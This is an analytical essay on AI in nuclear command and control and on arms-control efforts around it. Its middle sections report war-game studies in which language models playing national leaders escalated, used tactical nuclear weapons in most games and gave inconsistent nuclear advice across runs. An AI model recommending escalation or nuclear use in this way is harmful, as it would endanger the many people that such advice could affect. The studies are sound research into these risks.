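By 2025 Shanahan had retired and was less worried about a machine that launches missiles, which he thought fairly easy to forbid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that AI is more likely to influence a nuclear decision from outside the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone has over 100 NC3 systems, and many more sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. An error in one model could pass through several others before it reached a president, who might not know that AI had been involved.

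Shanahan is especially concerned about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An analyst might use one to help draft a report on a non-nuclear subject, and that report might later shape a nuclear plan. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any such use in assessments that support nuclear options. He also warns about AI agents, which can act across computer systems with little supervision.

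Shanahan grants that AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning, helping verify arms control agreements and making warheads safer. But better tracking could help an enemy find mobile launchers and submarines. He expects the risks to outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

### What is known about AI in nuclear command

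Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Later in the same article, he quotes a statement that is hard to reconcile with this: in March 2025 Gen. Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with people in charge. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that in March 2026 his successor, Richard Correll, called AI "now integral" to the command's mission, referring to the analysis of large streams of data. The public evidence supports Klare's forecast that machines would interpret more of the information, but it doesn't show that they draw up nuclear options for the president.

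Less is known about Russia and China than about the United States. Klare points to a national command centre that Russia opened in 2014 to collect data on threats and guide senior officers, and to President Putin's remark in 2020 that all command posts could receive updates in real time. We can learn little about AI from either. China's missile force began automating its command system in the late 1990s, and the Pentagon reported in 2021 that Beijing wanted AI throughout its armed forces by 2027. All three countries have said that people will control nuclear launches.

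The spending figures Klare cites are a poor guide to how far the automation has gone, because they don't show how much is for AI. In 2020 he cited a Congressional Budget Office projection that modernising NC3 would cost $77 billion over ten years, and by 2026 his figure was $154 billion. Both are the office's totals for nuclear command, communications and early warning, including the cost of running existing systems. In the office's 2025 estimate, modernisation accounted for about $79 billion of the $154 billion. The totals also cover different decades, 2019–2028 and 2025–2034, so they don't show that one programme doubled in price.

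### Generative AI and the Anthropic dispute

In March 2026 Klare extended his warning to generative AI in *AI Goes to War* (Klare, 2026), which he wrote for the left-wing magazine *The Nation* rather than for the association. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prompted the article.

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced models. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials replied that they planned neither, but that a company couldn't tell the Pentagon how to use AI. During the negotiations Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, asked whether Anthropic would object to Claude helping to shoot down missiles in a nuclear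 war. Amodei reportedly said it would not object.

The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California court found one designation unconstitutional in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, in September.

Klare thought the exchange about missiles deserved the most concern. He writes that AI is going into "every aspect of NC3" and will generate responses to an attack, from limited strikes to full retaliation. He infers this from unclassified material, and Michael's question supports a much narrower claim, because shooting down a missile is defensive and kills nobody if the alarm is false. Klare's claim that language models sometimes make things up is better supported. He adds that in war games Claude, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama have all tended to favour escalation, including hasty nuclear use.

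### War games with language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions available.

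Full strategic war was rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

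In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for the last move in a board game where the opponent could not retaliate and launching always won. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt but in none with the same prompt in Japanese.

GPT-5.2 took part in all these experiments, which makes it possible to see how much the set-up matters.

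| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a country until a fixed last turn | Every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, in English | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | Every run |

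Part of the gap between Payne's results and those of Jensen and colleagues arises because Payne's games included many decisions, about 31 on average, counting both sides. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, about 47% of such games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹), which is still well below 95%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the games themselves, in which a model could win or lose and each move provoked the next.

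Under Payne's deadlines, the models knew when they would lose, but they had as long to think as before. The deadlines therefore do not test Klare's fear of shrinking decision time.

Klare's remark about Claude, ChatGPT and Llama fits an older experiment better. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, all now long out of date, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated unpredictably at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

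Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. In 24% of the escalation questions, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. This inconsistency may matter more than the averages to a commander who wants advice, because a commander who asked only once could not detect it.

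## What became of the proposed arms-control measures

Klare doubted that one treaty could cover both a drone that hunts submarines and software that advises a president. In December 2020 he proposed a "framework strategy" of five steps, from conferences and private meetings of experts to binding treaties. He meant each step to make the next easier. Experts who had met in private could brief their governments, and officials who had learned what the other side feared could exchange promises and later make some of them legally binding.

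Klare changed the order of his proposed measures once, between the 2020 article and the 2023 chapter. The article put official stability talks ahead of measures that a government takes alone. By the time of the chapter, Russia had invaded Ukraine and President Biden had suspended the talks, so Klare moved the unilateral measures forward.

| Step | What Klare wanted | Already under way by December 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
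|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness-building | Research, conferences, hearings in Congress | German conferences; the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | UN bodies debate the danger regularly |
| Unofficial talks | Meetings of Chinese, Russian and American experts | Pugwash workshops; a US-Chinese dialogue on AI | No known agreement on limits |
| Unilateral and joint measures | Rules for military AI, safeguards for nuclear command | The Pentagon's AI principles | Several pledges of human control; less support for shared codes |
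| Stability talks | Regular US-Russian and US-Chinese talks | A US-Russian dialogue without results | New START has expired |
| Agreements | Non-binding pledges first, then treaties | CCW talks on autonomous weapons | One US-Chinese statement, no treaty |

Most of the measures Klare recommended had already been started. He acknowledges this, and says he drew on tools that arms control advocates had developed over many years. So a measure that came after 2020 may not have been influenced by him at all.

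### Warnings and unofficial talks

Klare admired the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban on autonomous weapons, but thought it addressed only one part of the problem, the danger to civilians. He wanted officials to hear about nuclear escalation too, and they now do. The UN Security Council debated AI and international security on 24 September 2025. Klare (2025) reports in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* that Pakistan's defence minister described his country's fighting with India that May as the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. In 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates took up the subject and issued the Rome Declaration.

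The US government had known about the risk of unintended escalation since at least 2021, when its own commission on AI described it. Yet at the Security Council debate Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. Klare seems to have assumed that governments held back partly because they didn't know the risks, but the American response suggests otherwise.

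Klare's model for unofficial talks was Pugwash, which has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. It gathered several dozen people in Geneva in December 2019 to discuss hypersonic weapons and held a workshop on cyberwar the following month. American and Chinese specialists have also met since 2019 in a dialogue on AI and security run by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In 2024 they published a shared glossary, similar to the common dictionary of terms that Klare suggests as one small first step for official talks.

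The effect of such meetings is hard to judge because participants usually agree not to reveal who said what. Klare's article can't have started the Brookings dialogue. The dialogue had been running for five years when the American and Chinese presidents made a joint statement on nuclear weapons and AI, so it may well have contributed to that statement.

### Promises of human control

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked American leaders to state publicly that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also recommended talks with both countries about automated command, and research into how to verify future agreements. It proposed an "automated escalation tripwire" that would stop military software from escalating without a person's approval in scenarios the parties had agreed on. Klare endorses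 all these proposals in the 2023 report.

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In December 2024, Congress stated in a defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

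On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This is the closest two nuclear powers have come to an arms-control agreement on AI. It defines no terms, provides no way to check compliance, and covers only the final decision. Russia was not a party to it.

All these promises came after Klare's December 2020 article, in which he called for humans to keep ultimate control of decision-support systems. But the commission's advice was more specific, went directly to the White House and matches the American promise more closely. The Pentagon also adopted its policy four months before the 2023 report appeared. There is some evidence that officials listened to the Arms Control Association. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, used its annual meeting to offer Russia and China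 nuclear talks without preconditions and suggested that the five main nuclear powers promise to keep a human in the loop. This shows the association had access to officials, though the United States had already made the promise by then.

Klare also wanted governments to agree on codes of conduct for military AI. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for its own AI use in February 2020. In February 2023, the United States proposed an international political declaration on responsible military use of AI. The first version included a provision on human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised version of November 2023 left it out. More than 50 countries eventually endorsed the revised declaration, though not Russia or China.

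Support for the documents produced at international summits on military AI has fallen since 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action at The Hague in February 2023. About as many endorsed a "blueprint" at Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and the United States and China were not among them.

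Progress has been slower on the measures that would require armed forces to change their equipment or plans. James Acton, a Carnegie scholar who writes about entanglement, has urged governments to separate nuclear from conventional command systems and to add internal barriers against cyberattacks that might reach the nuclear systems by accident. No nuclear power has publicly committed to either, and American commanders have said that the two systems must overlap. Klare also suggests that a country might signal when its hypersonic missiles carry only conventional warheads, but an enemy under attack has little reason to believe the signal unless inspectors or a visible difference in the missile can confirm it.

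### Talks between governments

Klare's hopes for official talks briefly looked realistic. In September 2021, American and Russian officials set up a working group on "Capabilities and Actions With Strategic Effects", which could have taken up hypersonic missiles and cyberattacks. The group had still not met when Russia invaded Ukraine the following February.

In the month Klare's report came out, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In September 2025 he offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but the two governments reached no formal agreement, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Klare had wanted the talks on its successor to include a discussion of new technologies.

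The United States and China held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, their first in almost five years. China broke them off in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. Yet the Lima statement came four months later, so a government may be willing to make a limited promise about AI while refusing to discuss its arsenal. This is some evidence against Klare's sequence, in which officials build an understanding through regular talks before they reach agreements.

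### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted on two resolutions about military AI. Mexico tabled one of them, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that bar any system from independently initiating a decision to use nuclear weapons. The preamble mentions several of the dangers Klare had described, including automation bias and less time to respond.

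The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists those against as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. They include every nuclear-armed state except China, India and Pakistan.

The wider resolution, 80/58, called for informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI in general. It passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it. (Slightly different totals in some accounts come from committee votes a few weeks earlier.)

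The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's objection that the new one might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". He thinks the same outlook explains the American vote on nuclear command. That outlook can hardly explain the British and French votes, since neither country opposed the wider resolution or abstained on it.

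The difference in wording may better explain why governments refused the Assembly's demand. Britain and France promise human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Assembly demanded control and oversight of whole command, control and communications systems, which would include a satellite's routine processing of data that no officer looks at. A government could keep the British and French promise and still refuse the Assembly's demand. This is an inference from the texts, and the governments may have had other reasons.

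General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, so the votes are useful mainly as evidence of what governments are willing to endorse. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the nuclear resolution as a cautious move limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

The United States stayed away from the Geneva exchange, held from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that most of the discussion concerned conventional war, and that proposals ranged from sharing information to a legal ban on AI in targeting. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants largely agreed that they should consult further.

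### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva veto

Governments have negotiated longest over autonomous weapons, in the CCW, a convention with 128 member states that decides by consensus. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. In September, a group of government experts adopted a report that advocates of a treaty considered badly watered down. The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November.

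Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority had backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, but by the early hours of Saturday 21 November the protocol had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and at about half past three the conference removed both.

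The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also describes the outcome as two more years of discussion with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, nevertheless called it a significant achievement.

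Supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate in a forum where no single country can block them. In 2020 Klare counted about two dozen states that favoured talks on a ban outside the CCW. Bergstrom, writing in 2019, thought a treaty outside it was likely impossible, but governments negotiated the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 that way, without the United States, Russia or China.

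Supporters also have enough votes to try again. In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it and China abstained. Support stood at 163 states in autumn 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Still, voting for further discussion commits a state to much less than joining a treaty would.

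If Bergstrom meant a treaty that the leading military powers would join, events so far support that view. Other governments could probably agree on one among themselves, and it might do some good by stigmatising the use of autonomous weapons or making them harder to buy and sell. It would do little about nuclear escalation, since the countries in Klare's scenarios would stay out. Similarly, none of the 74 countries that were parties to the nuclear ban treaty by October 2025 has nuclear weapons.

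### Klare's three priorities for treaties

If the major powers were ready for binding agreements, Klare would begin with a ban on attacking each other's nuclear command systems by cyberattack or missile. He suggests a joint pledge against cyberattacks as a first step. Acton concedes that nobody could verify such a pledge in the usual way, but argues that states could enforce it because a victim could detect an intrusion and retaliate. Enforcement works only if the victim finds the intrusion and identifies the culprit. Retaliation could also start the escalation the pledge is meant to prevent.

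The major powers have not adopted Klare's proposed ban on attacking nuclear command centres. India and Pakistan have a related agreement from 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and they exchange lists of the covered sites every January. If a similar agreement on command centres broke down, an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but a centre left off the list to keep it secret would be unprotected. The entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems adds another problem, because a government could protect an ordinary military headquarters by installing a nuclear communications link there. The ban would be much easier to agree on if states first separated the two systems, as Acton recommends.

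Klare's next priority is to prevent swarms of autonomous weapons from attacking missile submarines, mobile missiles and other second-strike forces. The UN and CCW talks have done almost nothing about this. They deal mainly with human control and the laws of war, which such an attack would not necessarily break.

A ban would also be hard to verify, because a drone allowed to follow attack submarines could also follow the missile submarines that the ban was meant to protect. Governments might do better to agree on behaviour they can observe, such as keeping uncrewed vessels away from the waters just outside each other's missile-submarine bases. But an agreement among the United States, Russia and China would not have bound Ukraine, so it would not have stopped Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers.

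Klare's remaining priority is to strictly limit automated decision support and keep it under ultimate human control. The requirement of human control has made more progress than anything else on his list, as the Lima statement shows, but strict limits have made almost no progress. During the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026, US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets. Maven is a conventional system, but its use shows how willing commanders are to rely on such software in a war.

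Xiaodon Liang, an analyst at the Arms Control Association, argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. A president who gives the launch order has kept the Lima promise, even if software selected which warnings to pass on and generated the only options. Shanahan's worry about AI outside the nuclear system is similar. The broader American, British and French wording partly meets the objection because it also covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. But it lets each government decide which actions are critical, and outsiders have no way to check.

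Rules on human control would be more useful if they specified what the person must be able to do. A government could require that officers see the raw data behind a warning, or that a second, independent sensor confirm it before any software proposes a response. It could also adopt the commission's tripwires. In 2020 Klare suggested that states exchange information on their rules for delegating decisions to machines, which might reveal whether two countries mean the same thing by human control. For now, governments would mostly have to take each other's word about their practices, because they can count missile silos by satellite but can't use satellites to check whether an officer had time to question a computer.

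### Whether restraint is the right remedy

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, challenges the idea behind all these measures. In a 2021 article, *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, he argues that a technology's effect on stability depends largely on who has it. He thinks wars become more likely when military power shifts towards states that want to overturn the existing order, and he counts Russia and China among them. On this view, the United States and its allies should try to keep their lead, and restraint could be dangerous if it helped their rivals catch up.

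The Trump administration has in effect chosen this course with its talk of a race for "global dominance" in AI. Kroenig's argument is strong when applied to limits that only one side would observe. If the United States gave up a weapon and China didn't, China might become more confident that it could win a war over Taiwan, and so more willing to start one.

Kroenig is mostly concerned with deliberate war, while Klare mostly warns about unintended nuclear use. A large American lead could deter China from attacking, but it could also make Chinese leaders fear for their few missile submarines, which would give them more reason to fire early once a war had begun. Which effect matters more depends on the likelihood of a deliberate attack, which neither man can measure.

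The two positions conflict less over some measures than others. A ban on drones that can find submarines would take away an American advantage, so Kroenig has good reason to object to it. The United States could require a second sensor to confirm an alarm, and move nuclear communications out of a conventional headquarters, without giving up any weapons, though these changes would cost money and might slow operations somewhat.
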